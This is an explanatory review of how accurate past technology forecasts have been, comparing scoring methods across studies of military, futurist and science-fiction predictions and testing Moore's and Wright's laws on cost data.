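The range in the first row follows from the other counts. Kott and Perconti say that 71 statements scored exactly 0 or 1. Since 15 statements scored below a half, at most 15 of the 71 scored 0 and at least 56 scored 1. Seven statements scored exactly a half, so the hit rate is eight points higher if the standard is "at least half" instead of "more than half". One borderline statement was about a combat aircraft with tilting rotors, and most of its assessors rated it half true.

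A 1955 forecast that fusion power stations would be running by 1975 would count as correct under the standard used for the 89% figure, because researchers have made progress on fusion and are still working on it. That standard may suit a laboratory director deciding what to fund, but it is little help in predicting whether a technology will arrive on time.

Kott and Perconti, like Albright, found large differences between fields. Statements about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4 times in 1,000 under the "at least half true" standard and about 35 times in 1,000 under the stricter one.

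Those odds are valid only if each statement is a separate piece of evidence, which is doubtful. At least a dozen of the 81 concern drones. Once engineers had small drones with cameras and digital radio links, the statements about scouting drones, a "web" of drones over the battlefield and palm-sized drones for front-line troops were likely to come true together.

The lowest-scoring category, weapons that hit targets in direct view, averaged only 0.50 over nine statements, but that average does not mean much because it includes two pairs of contradictory forecasts. Two statements forecast laser weapons and electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and two others, from a different source, forecast that neither kind of weapon would be available. At most one statement in each pair could be right, so at least two of the nine had to be wrong. Leaving out all four would raise the average for the whole physical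 group by only about two points, so the gap between the groups would remain.

The 0.76 should be treated with care for other reasons too. Some of the forecasts were easy. For example, the policy analyst's book of 2000 predicted that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS would track enemy forces, which JSTARS, a radar aircraft, had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' qualifications, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". This made cautious writers look bolder than they were and could count against them unfairly. The study also appeared in 2018, when some of the forecasts it counted as failures still had two years to come true.

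Kott and Perconti consider it a more serious limit that their study, like most others, leaves out technologies that none of its sources foresaw.

They compare their result with a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente of forecasts about mental health care. In 1981, researchers in that field set out 18 scenarios and predicted that nine would happen within thirty years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Unlike most of the other studies, this one has a clear chance rate, which is one half. Somebody tossing a coin for each scenario would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging, but 18 predictions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

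### Databases of dated forecasts

The US Department of Defense hired the Tauri Group, a consulting firm that later became part of BryceTech, to score old forecasts as a baseline for judging new forecasting tools. The first project checked about 300 forecasts and led to an article by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. A larger report by their colleague Carie Mullins followed the first project in August 2012, before the article appeared. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts for the larger report extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, considered 2,092 specific enough to assess, and were able to verify 1,055.

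These studies treat a forecast as a claim about when something will happen. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, but fails if it happens in 1995, even though that is before the predicted date.

Kott and Perconti report that, by this rule, 38% to 39% of the forecasts in Fye's study that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those that looked further. Fye's team tested nine attributes and found that only how far ahead a forecast looked and the forecasting method had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as continuing a measured trend, did better than qualitative ones. The team also found that forecasts about computers and robots were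 more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

Mullins's 2012 report reached similar conclusions about forecast length and method. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, cited both in arguing for quantitative models of AI progress in place of broad guesses about when AI would reach human level. He added that the right measure of progress isn't always easy to choose.

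A later study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, tested whether the findings hold for longer forecasts and outside technology. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned the study and chose 17 documents for it, mostly from the 1960s to the 1980s. Mullins's team extracted forecasts made at least ten years ahead from 16 of the documents and verified the outcomes of 435, of which 152 (35%) succeeded. The 128 technology forecasts had a similar success rate, 37%, but only 18% of the forecasts about the economy succeeded.

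The table shows her results by method. It leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Documents | Forecasts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 3 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 1 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 5 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 4 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgement | 1 | 61 | 16% |

Mullins concludes that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion. Her statistical test strongly supports this, but it treats the 61 expert forecasts as independent, when they all came from one 1964 RAND study. That study may have done badly because its experts tackled unusually ambitious questions, or because the wording was poor. For example, the experts predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

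Accuracy varied just as widely within the quantitative group. In a NASA forecast of space activity, 68% of the predictions were correct, compared with 43% in a United Nations forecast of city populations and 20% in a forecast of world agriculture. The choice of document clearly affected the results a great deal, and the study covers too few documents to separate that effect from the effect of the method.

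The timing rule also produces some odd verdicts. Open Philanthropy cites a 1975 forecast that listed the antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins's team marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in work in 1990 at 55.2%. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the forecast failed because the share had reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early. Other forecasts had no date to test, such as the one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

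### Do longer forecasts do worse?

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply after ten years, but a 2018 study by Mullins found no such fall. In her data, 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 36% of those for more than 20. This could be good news for long-range forecasting.

The 30% rule makes the comparison misleading, however, because it gives longer forecasts more room. A ten-year forecast can be three years early or late, so it covers seven calendar years. A 30-year forecast can be nine years early or late, so it covers 19. Mullins's model of random guessing assumes that an event could fall anywhere in a period of 59 years. On that assumption:

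- A ten-year guess succeeds with probability 7 / 59, or 12%.
- A 30-year guess succeeds with probability 19 / 59, or 32%.

The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing. A 30-year forecast with the 36% success rate of its group would do only slightly better than guessing. So if we accept the model, the longer forecasts showed less skill despite the equal hit rates. Muehlhauser does not find the model convincing, and the 59-year period is fairly arbitrary. But for any fixed period, longer forecasts are more likely to be right by luck.

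Mullins averaged over forecasts of all lengths to get a single chance rate of 21%, and concluded that every method did better than guessing. This is true of trend analysis, models and scenarios, which scored well above 21%, but expert forecasts scored 17% after she removed outliers. She tested whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing, and a nonsignificant result is not evidence that the method was better.

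Both research teams also report that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. The driverless-car promises, by contrast, were all too early. However, Mullins's study could calculate a date error only for events that had happened, and only 236 of the 423 forecasts in her analysis entered the calculation. She cites a forecast that flying cars would be commonplace by 2010. They still aren't, so nobody can say how many years too early the forecast was, and it is left out of the average. The most optimistic forecasts are therefore the most likely to be missing.

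### What experts were better at

In the 2013 article, expert judgement produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, while quantitative methods predicted dates more accurately. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that trends are best for predicting when. This makes sense because an engineer may know that a design will work without knowing when somebody will pay for it.

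Mullins found the opposite in 2018. Only about a third of the events in the expert forecasts had happened at all, compared with about two-thirds for quantitative trends. The experts' dates were wrong by an average of ten years, compared with about five for the trends. Her expert forecasts came from a single study, so her result can't refute the earlier finding, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on it.

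Tetlock's tournaments on politics and economics are a cleaner test of whether expertise helps, because experts gave probabilities on questions both inside and outside their own fields. Scores reproduced by Open Philanthropy imply that on questions one or two years ahead, these probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average for specialists and non-specialists alike. On longer-range questions, mostly three to five years ahead, specialists were off by about 16 points and non-specialists by about 14. Specialists' forecasts were slightly better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, but only on the shorter-range questions. These results fit Wise's finding that specific expertise made no difference, though elections and growth rates may be harder for specialists to predict than machines are.

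### Why the hit rates cannot be averaged

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890 to 1940 | Various | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 | Up to 33 | Average grade of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare | 20 to 30 | Working system exists, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |
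| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Mostly under 20 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38% to 39% up to ten years, then 14% |
| Mullins's 2012 report, as told by New Space Economy | 1,055 on technology | Short to long | Event happened close to the predicted time | Six of eight methods beat guessing |
| Mullins, 2018 | 435, of which 128 on technology | 10 or more | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 35%; technology 37% |

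The unweighted average of Albright's 45%, Kott and Perconti's 76% and Mullins's 35% is 52%. Weighting each study by its number of forecasts gives 42%. Neither average measures forecasting accuracy, because the three studies would often score the same forecast differently.

Suppose someone forecast in 1990 that builders would use bricklaying robots by 2020, and that the first robot started work in 2005 but most builders still lay bricks by hand. Kott and Perconti would call the forecast entirely true, since a working system existed before the date. Mullins would call it wrong, because 2005 falls outside the window from 2011 to 2029. Albright's judges might split between "okay" and "not yet", depending on how many robots they thought the forecast required. Wise could count it as on the way to fulfilment.

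The studies also overlap. Mullins's 2018 sample includes 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, of which 12 (37.5%) succeeded. These may not be on the list that Albright's panel judged, but averaging the studies' results would count the same two forecasters twice. Other results use different units. The forecasting project TechCast, which Kott and Perconti also mention, reports how many years its forecasts missed by rather than how many were right.

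Comparing Kahn and Wiener's forecasts fairly with those of the 1990s military writers would require rescoring both lists by the same rule and adjusting for how hard each item was to predict.

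## The disputed records of well-known futurists

In 2022, Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and tried to adjust for difficulty. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study. He argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to know whether people's record at long-range prediction was bad enough to dismiss such claims. He concluded that the record looked fine. Less than three months later, the software engineer Dan Luu (2022) published *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, in which no futurist with enough clear predictions to score got more than 10% right. Luu also accused Karnofsky of overstating the evidence.

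### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky picked the three writers because he remembered that people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for entertaining stories, so he hoped to avoid choosing people whose forecasts happened to come true. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) reports Arb's results. In about eight weeks, the Arb team gathered 475 files, roughly a third of the writers' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions with software and by hand. It ignored the fiction and dropped predictions that had no bearing on technology. Scorers gave each prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if unambiguously wrong.

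They also rated how difficult the prediction had been when the writer made it:

1. People generally knew it already.
2. Experts agreed on it.
3. It was speculative but followed the trend.
4. It went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed.
5. It was prescient, with no trend to go on.

The table gives Karnofsky's counts for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5, and the percentages leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses.

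| Writer | Predictions | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | All | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Asimov | Difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% |
| Clarke | All | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Clarke | Difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% |
| Heinlein | All | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| Heinlein | Difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% |

Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's unserious. He puts Heinlein's accuracy at about 35%, slightly above the figure in his own table. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to see the person they were calling, study documents and read passages from books. He also expected that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

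Without the difficult predictions, the three writers score almost the same, at 42% for Asimov, 45% for Clarke and 42% for Heinlein. Heinlein's poor record therefore comes almost entirely from 17 difficult predictions, 16 of which were wrong. Many of them were about space travel.

Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on predictions rated difficult than on the rest, when a good measure of difficulty should show the opposite. The numbers are small enough that this could be due to chance, but hindsight may also have made a detailed prediction that came true seem more prescient than an equally detailed one that failed. Leech describes a related problem in judging correctness. He often smirked at a claim from the 1950s, then realised it had come true under another name.

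Clarke's results in Arb's spreadsheet depended heavily on small scoring decisions. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke wrote that the descendants of factory robots would work as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear plant inspectors, "cybernetic companions" and astronauts. Arb split the sentence up and marked the first four jobs right and the companions wrong. A scorer who kept the sentence whole would have had to mark it wrong. Elsewhere the book compares unstable atoms to teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers" and mentions stratocruiser accidents. Arb counted this as a failed forecast of flying cars, although it reads more like a joke.

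Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave each one the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Clarke wrote in 1960 that "the time will certainly come" when surgeons could operate a world away from their patients, and that every hospital could then call on the best specialists. He gave no deadline, but Arb assigned the prediction to 1997 and marked it wrong, noting that remote surgery is "rare and dodgy". In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in France, so Clarke was right that remote surgery was feasible, though wrong about its adoption.

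Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got corrected, and some took up the offer when Karnofsky posted his essay on the forum LessWrong. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that a "giant radar net" run by an electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb first counted this as right because aircraft have autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein meant central control, and Arb's data collector changed the score to ambiguous, though the reader still thought the prediction was wrong. The same reader argued that Heinlein deserved credit for saying that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The data collector replied that Heinlein meant mass travel, because the passage leading up to the statement describes a frail aunt who has retired to the Moon.

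In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer later had a language model repeat Arb's scoring of one newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article and the model found 15. Ten of the 15 were also on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. The model generally scored more harshly. An earlier model had found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, so scorers can disagree about how many predictions a text contains as well as whether they came true.

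### Luu's stricter count

Luu also tried to avoid choosing his own subjects, and started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Three of them had made enough concrete predictions for him to calculate a hit rate:

- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google, got 7%.
- Michio Kaku, a physicist and broadcaster, got 3% in the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*.
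- Patrick Dixon, a business author, got 10% in his 1998 book *Futurewise*.

Others on the list had made forecasts that were mostly too vague or too far ahead to check. He found a few checkable claims from them, and nearly all were wrong. For example, the physicist Gerard O'Neill forecast many space colonies by about 2010.

Luu graded each prediction as written, so if it joined two claims with "and", both had to be true. He excluded statements that something "may" happen, because nothing could prove them false. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, one commenter found it unfair to criticise futurists for excessive certainty while refusing to grade their uncertain statements. On reflection, the commenter decided the rule was reasonable, since a "may" without a probability can't be scored. Even so, under this rule a cautious writer is graded only on his least cautious statements.

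He blames the poor results on futurists understanding their subjects only superficially, relying on one or two big ideas and failing to study past errors. Dixon, for example, correctly saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but didn't consider how this would affect demand for lines. Paul Ehrlich, a pessimist who was not on the list, opened a 1968 book by forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

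For contrast, Luu looked at people he remembered as having been right. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about his industry in 2004, and Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9, or 7 to 8 if predictions only have to point in the right direction. Yegge thought this scoring was too kind. In internal memos from the 1990s, which became public in the case against the company, people at Microsoft foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. Luu thinks these people did well because they knew their subject in depth and criticised their own mistakes.

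The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, but he mostly bet against other people's rash claims. Like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, such bets are easy to get right and give little information about what will change.

Luu admits that choosing these people from memory could bias the comparison. Yegge made few predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years, while Kurzweil's covered up to twenty. The Microsoft memos gave no dates, so Luu judged their general vision instead of applying his own scoring rule. He also mentions an exception at Microsoft, Steve Ballmer, who presumably knew as much about computing as his predecessors but said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant market share. Wise found that expertise in a field made no difference to accuracy, so Luu's explanation needs better evidence than a few well-remembered successes.

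### Kurzweil's score, from 86% to 3%

Several people have scored Kurzweil's predictions, so his record is the best test of how much the scoring method matters. The 86% figure comes from his own count, which his business partner Peter Diamandis publicised. Kurzweil judged 115 of 147 predictions correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, his score is 78%.

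Volunteers on LessWrong assessed the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In 2013 one group graded 172 predictions about 2009, and in 2020 another graded 105 about 2019.

| Scorer | Predictions | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | Grades of "true" or "weakly true", leaving out undecided ones | About half |
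| Volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | Same | About a quarter |
| Volunteers, 2020 | Same 105 | "True" was the most common grade | 13% |
| Volunteers, 2020 | Same 105 | Average grade closest to "true" | 3% |
| Luu | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | True as written | 7% |
| Luu, with three arguable cases added | 62 | Same | 11% |

The 2013 figure is weakly supported. Eight people took part, but only the organiser, Stuart Armstrong, graded every prediction, and only one other person graded more than half.

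The three results for 2020 all use the same grades, from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false". If six people give a prediction 1 and four give it 5, the prediction is true by its most common grade, but its average is (6 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 10 = 2.6, between "weakly true" and "cannot decide". Graders were similarly split on Kurzweil's prediction that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people, would be very effective and widely used. The most common grade was 1, but there were many 4s and 5s, and the average was about 2.5. The forum post *dan luu on futurist predictions* suggests that the graders interpreted "widely used" differently.

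Karnofsky totalled all the grades, of which 52% were "false" and 12% "true". Luu objects that the volunteers skipped questions at will, so a total doesn't show what share of the predictions came true. He prefers to average the grades for each prediction, which leaves only 3 of the 105 true, and says Karnofsky's method inflated Kurzweil's score. Karnofsky's totals were a poor measure, but they didn't consistently favour Kurzweil, because averaging also reduces the share of false predictions, to 30% (32 of 105). When graders disagree, the average moves towards the middle, so clear successes and clear failures both look rarer.

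Luu's grades for single predictions show how much depends on the wording:

- **"Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use" by 2019.** Luu marked this wrong because of the "and". Neural networks were in wide use by then, in speech recognition and translation among other things, while genetic algorithms remained a minor technique. A scorer who split the sentence would give Kurzweil credit for the half that turned out to matter most.
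- **A $1,000 computer performs a trillion calculations per second in 2009.** Luu calls this technically true but left it out of his count, because he considers the measure too crude to mean anything.
- **Translation machines are much better by 2019 and people routinely use them in conversation.** Luu marked this right, while calling it basically meaningless. By his own rule about "and" it should probably have failed, since few people routinely talked through a translation machine in 2019.

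If we count the neural networks and the $1,000 computer as right, Luu's figure rises from 7% (4 out of 59) to 10% (6 out of 60). If our only change is to mark the translation machines wrong, it falls to 5%. Such disputes leave the score far below 86%, which would require 51 of the 59 predictions to be right.

Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads and driverless cars would be "in use, mostly on highways" by 2009. They were not, but in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless car service to the public on ordinary city streets, without intelligent roads. Kurzweil was right that the technology was feasible, but wrong about its form and eleven years too early. He gets a good deal of credit from scorers who care about the direction of technology, but none from those who care only about the date. Karnofsky places Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He thinks Kurzweil will look prescient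 but early if AI does transform this century, and badly mistaken if it does not.

Luu argues that Kurzweil's successful predictions were not his bold ones, though bold forecasters may deserve some allowance for failures of this kind. The successes included the forecast that the world economy would not collapse and the one about cochlear implants, whose use had kept growing slowly. The Wikipedia list leaves out at least one good prediction, which Kurzweil made in 1990, that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000. A computer did so in 1997. The list also leaves out his incorrect forecast that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019.

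Another of Kurzweil's forecasts about lifespan was wrong from the start because it relied on incorrect data. In 2001 he wrote that people were adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within a decade. Luu puts the actual gain at the time at 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The US rate would therefore have had to grow fivefold in ten years rather than double.

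### Feasibility, dates and social effects

In his forum post *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser rated futurists better at judging feasibility than at predicting dates or social effects. He also thinks that futurists who respected known physics judged feasibility far better than educated people of their day did.

Arb's data allow a rough check because Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from Karnofsky's totals gives the totals for the second.

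| Writer | Right about the technology itself | Right about its interaction with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did better on the technology itself, which supports Muehlhauser. Part of the gap may arise because a prediction about a machine's use fails automatically if nobody builds the machine, as in Wise's study. A commenter under the post gave another reason, using airships as an example. Many writers before the First World War described what airships would do in war and trade. Nearly all were wrong, because the uses depended on drag and the strength of the frame, and a writer could know that an airship would fly without knowing those details.

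Muehlhauser's favourable view of futurists also depends on how he treats technologies that nobody has built. He looks at whether informed opinion increasingly considers them feasible. Very few intellectuals in 1955 thought a machine with general intelligence was feasible, more did by 1980, and still more did when he wrote, so he counted the question as leaning in favour of the early believers. This is a sensible way to guess, but opinion can follow fashion, so a futurist who gets credit this way may lose it later.

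By 2019 Muehlhauser was more doubtful that anyone could learn much from old forecasts. He cited vague wording, missing data, unstated probabilities, weak incentives and the lack of a baseline. He also argued that studies can rarely show why some forecasts did better than others, and that past forecasting may not resemble the forecasting people do now.

Arb used a difficulty scale to try to make up for the missing baseline, but hindsight limits how well this could work. Luu's comparison of good and bad predictors can't show why the good ones did better, because Yegge and the Microsoft executives differed from Kurzweil in their subjects and in how far ahead they looked, as well as in their knowledge.

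### Whether forecasts about AI are more careful

A central disagreement between Karnofsky and Luu is whether past forecasting resembles modern forecasting. Karnofsky thinks modern forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, should do better than the casual remarks of three novelists. The novelists gave no probabilities and little reasoning, while AI forecasters can draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours. Many of those staff have also had calibration training. He adds that even if the AI forecasts are no better than Asimov's, or even Heinlein's, the possibility of transformative AI is serious enough to deserve much more attention.

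Luu replies that the record behind the argument was not fine. He would count near misses as misses and would not score many of the predictions that Arb marked right. One of these was only a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

The first objection explains only part of the gap. If we count every ambiguous case and near miss in Arb's data as wrong, the hit rates fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein, still far above Luu's 3% to 10%. The rest of the gap must come from which statements the scorers accepted as predictions, how strictly they read them, and real differences between the forecasters. Luu thinks the novelists would still beat the futurists he scored under stricter rules.

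Luu also doubts that careful methods make AI forecasts reliable. In his view, good forecasters can state probabilities because they understand their data, and adding a probability to a guess doesn't improve it. His example is a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which used biological comparisons to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need and when people could afford it. The model's probability for this century depends heavily on how much cheaper computing becomes, ranging from 34% with no further improvement to 88% with unlimited free computing. Luu says that the estimate of future prices came from someone without deep expertise in chips, and that the elaborate model makes the result look more certain than a plain guess would.

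Luu's first version of this criticism contained a mistake. He wrote that a sixfold improvement in computing raised the model's answer from 34% to 52%. A commenter, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, pointed out that the comparison was between no improvement and an improvement of 144 × 6, or 864 times. Reaching 78% would take a further ten-thousandfold improvement. The future fall in computing costs is uncertain, but an error of that size would be very large, so the model is less sensitive than Luu had claimed. Luu corrected the post and called his mistake "fairly major", but kept his conclusion.

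A reader of Karnofsky's essay went further than Luu and guessed that serious reports would do somewhat worse than the novelists, because their authors want to look respectable. Arb's data collector answered that the novelists had a strong incentive to entertain. Neither offered data, but Kahn and Wiener's book is a partial test. It was a serious work by professionals, and Albright's panel judged about 45% of its list correct, almost the same as Asimov's 44% and Clarke's 47%. The scoring rules differed, so the comparison can't show that effort is useless, but it gives no sign of the improvement Karnofsky expects. Kahn and Wiener also lacked calibration training and today's research on forecasting, which Karnofsky considers important.

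Another reader thought the comparison was weak, because an AI that does science faster than people would change far more than a phone with a screen. Arb's scale has a level for predictions that go beyond any existing trend, level 5, but it contains too few cases to give a useful base rate. Clarke made most of the predictions in the study, and only three of his reached that level.

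## Tests of extrapolating from trends

Anyone can rerun a rule for extrapolating a trend, whereas Clarke's forecasts can't be redone under stricter rules. In a hindcast, a researcher hides the data after some past year, applies the rule to the earlier data and compares the forecast with the hidden figures. The forecasts are dated numbers, so their wording isn't vague, and a single technology can provide hundreds of them. The studies by Fye's team and Mullins had already found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate about dates than expert opinion. Hindcasts add thousands more tests of trend extrapolation, nearly all of them about cost.

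### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked several measures of progress and found that the number of transistors on a chip followed a smooth curve. It doubled about every two years. Researchers now also use the name for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

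cost = B × e^(−μt)

Here t is the time in years, μ is the rate of decline and B is a constant that sets the starting level.

Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the manufacture of aeroplanes, proposed that cost depends on how many units people have made so far. Each time that total doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production and w measures how strongly cost responds to it. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reports that the cost of Ford's Model T, for example, followed Wright's law quite well.

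Solar panels show why the two laws usually give similar forecasts. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the logarithm of the panels' cost fell by an average of 0.121 a year, while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by an average of 0.318.

- By Moore's law, the cost falls by 1 − e^(−0.121), or 11%, a year.
- By Wright's law, w is 0.121 / 0.318 = 0.38, so each doubling of production cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−0.38), or 23%.
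- At that rate of growth, cumulative production doubles every 2.2 years, and a 23% cut every 2.2 years is again about 11% a year.

As long as production grows at a steady rate, nobody can tell from the data whether costs follow Moore's law or Wright's law. The two laws give different forecasts when that rate changes. If the growth rate of cumulative production halved, Moore's law would still give an 11% annual fall in cost, but Wright's would give only 6%. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels therefore needs to know which law is right, and past costs alone seldom show this. Lafond and colleagues also point out that lower costs can increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

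Moore's original law stayed true partly because it became a target for the chip industry. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the American semiconductor industry's association adopted it in a formal technology roadmap. Chip makers and their suppliers could then use the roadmap, which most technologies lack, to plan for the next doubling.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later counts fell within the forecast's ranges. But four years is short compared with 44 years of data, and a range can contain every outcome just because it is wide.

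### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran a much larger test. They collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including computer memory, industrial chemicals, aluminium and beer. They tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four alternatives, one of which made cost depend only on annual production. For each year in a series, they fitted each law to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year.

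Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. The most complex formula, which combined the two laws, fit past data well, but its errors for later years were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A formula with more parameters can fit random variation in past data that doesn't recur.

A typical cost forecast is wrong by about 9% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty. The reported error growth of "2.5% per year" refers to the square root of the logarithm of the error, which grew in a straight line, and not to the percentage error in cost. This root error starts at about 0.17 and rises by 0.025 for each year ahead. At ten years it is 0.42, its square is 0.18, and 10^0.18 gives the factor of 1.5.

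A forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 might be useful to an engineer if the technology's cost falls tenfold in a decade, but nearly useless if it falls by a fifth. Forecast errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws. Nagy and colleagues got some of their best forecasts for beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium, whose costs had changed slowly.

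Lafond and colleagues later compared the two main laws on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's. Cumulative production is a running total, so a single year's boom or slump barely changes it, and for most products it rises fairly smoothly over time. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, and errors in that prediction could easily erase Wright's small lead.

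### How forecast errors grow

A forecast of cost is much more useful with a range around it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide that range should be if costs follow a random walk with drift. In this model the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

ln(cost next year) = ln(cost this year) + μ + shock

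μ is negative if the cost is falling. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so the shocks add up. Fitting a straight line to the data instead means assuming that cost returns to the line after a bad year.

To forecast, one takes the average yearly change over the past m changes and continues it for τ years from the latest cost. If σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks (the paper writes it as K), the variance of the forecast error is:

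σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first part, σ²τ, comes from future shocks to the technology over the τ years of the forecast. The second, σ²τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is σ²/m. Over τ years, an error in the yearly rate is multiplied by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ².

Suppose a technology's log cost has fallen by an average of 0.1 a year over ten yearly changes, with σ = 0.15, and we want to forecast its cost ten years from now.

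- The central forecast is e^(−0.1 × 10) = e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost.
- The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 10²/10) = 0.0225 × 20 = 0.45.
- The standard deviation is √0.45 = 0.67.
- One standard deviation either way gives e^(−1.67) to e^(−0.33), or 19% to 72% of today's cost.

About a third of outcomes should fall outside that range, and there is a 7% chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does now. Half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the drift, because the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the data record, m. When the horizon is longer than the record, this uncertainty accounts for more than half. Twenty years ahead, the same data give a central forecast of 14% of today's cost, with a range of 4% to 43%.

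Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only five yearly changes in cost. Errors grew with the forecast horizon τ in the way the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula assumes that one year's shock is unrelated to the next, but a year in which costs fell unusually fast tended to be followed by another.

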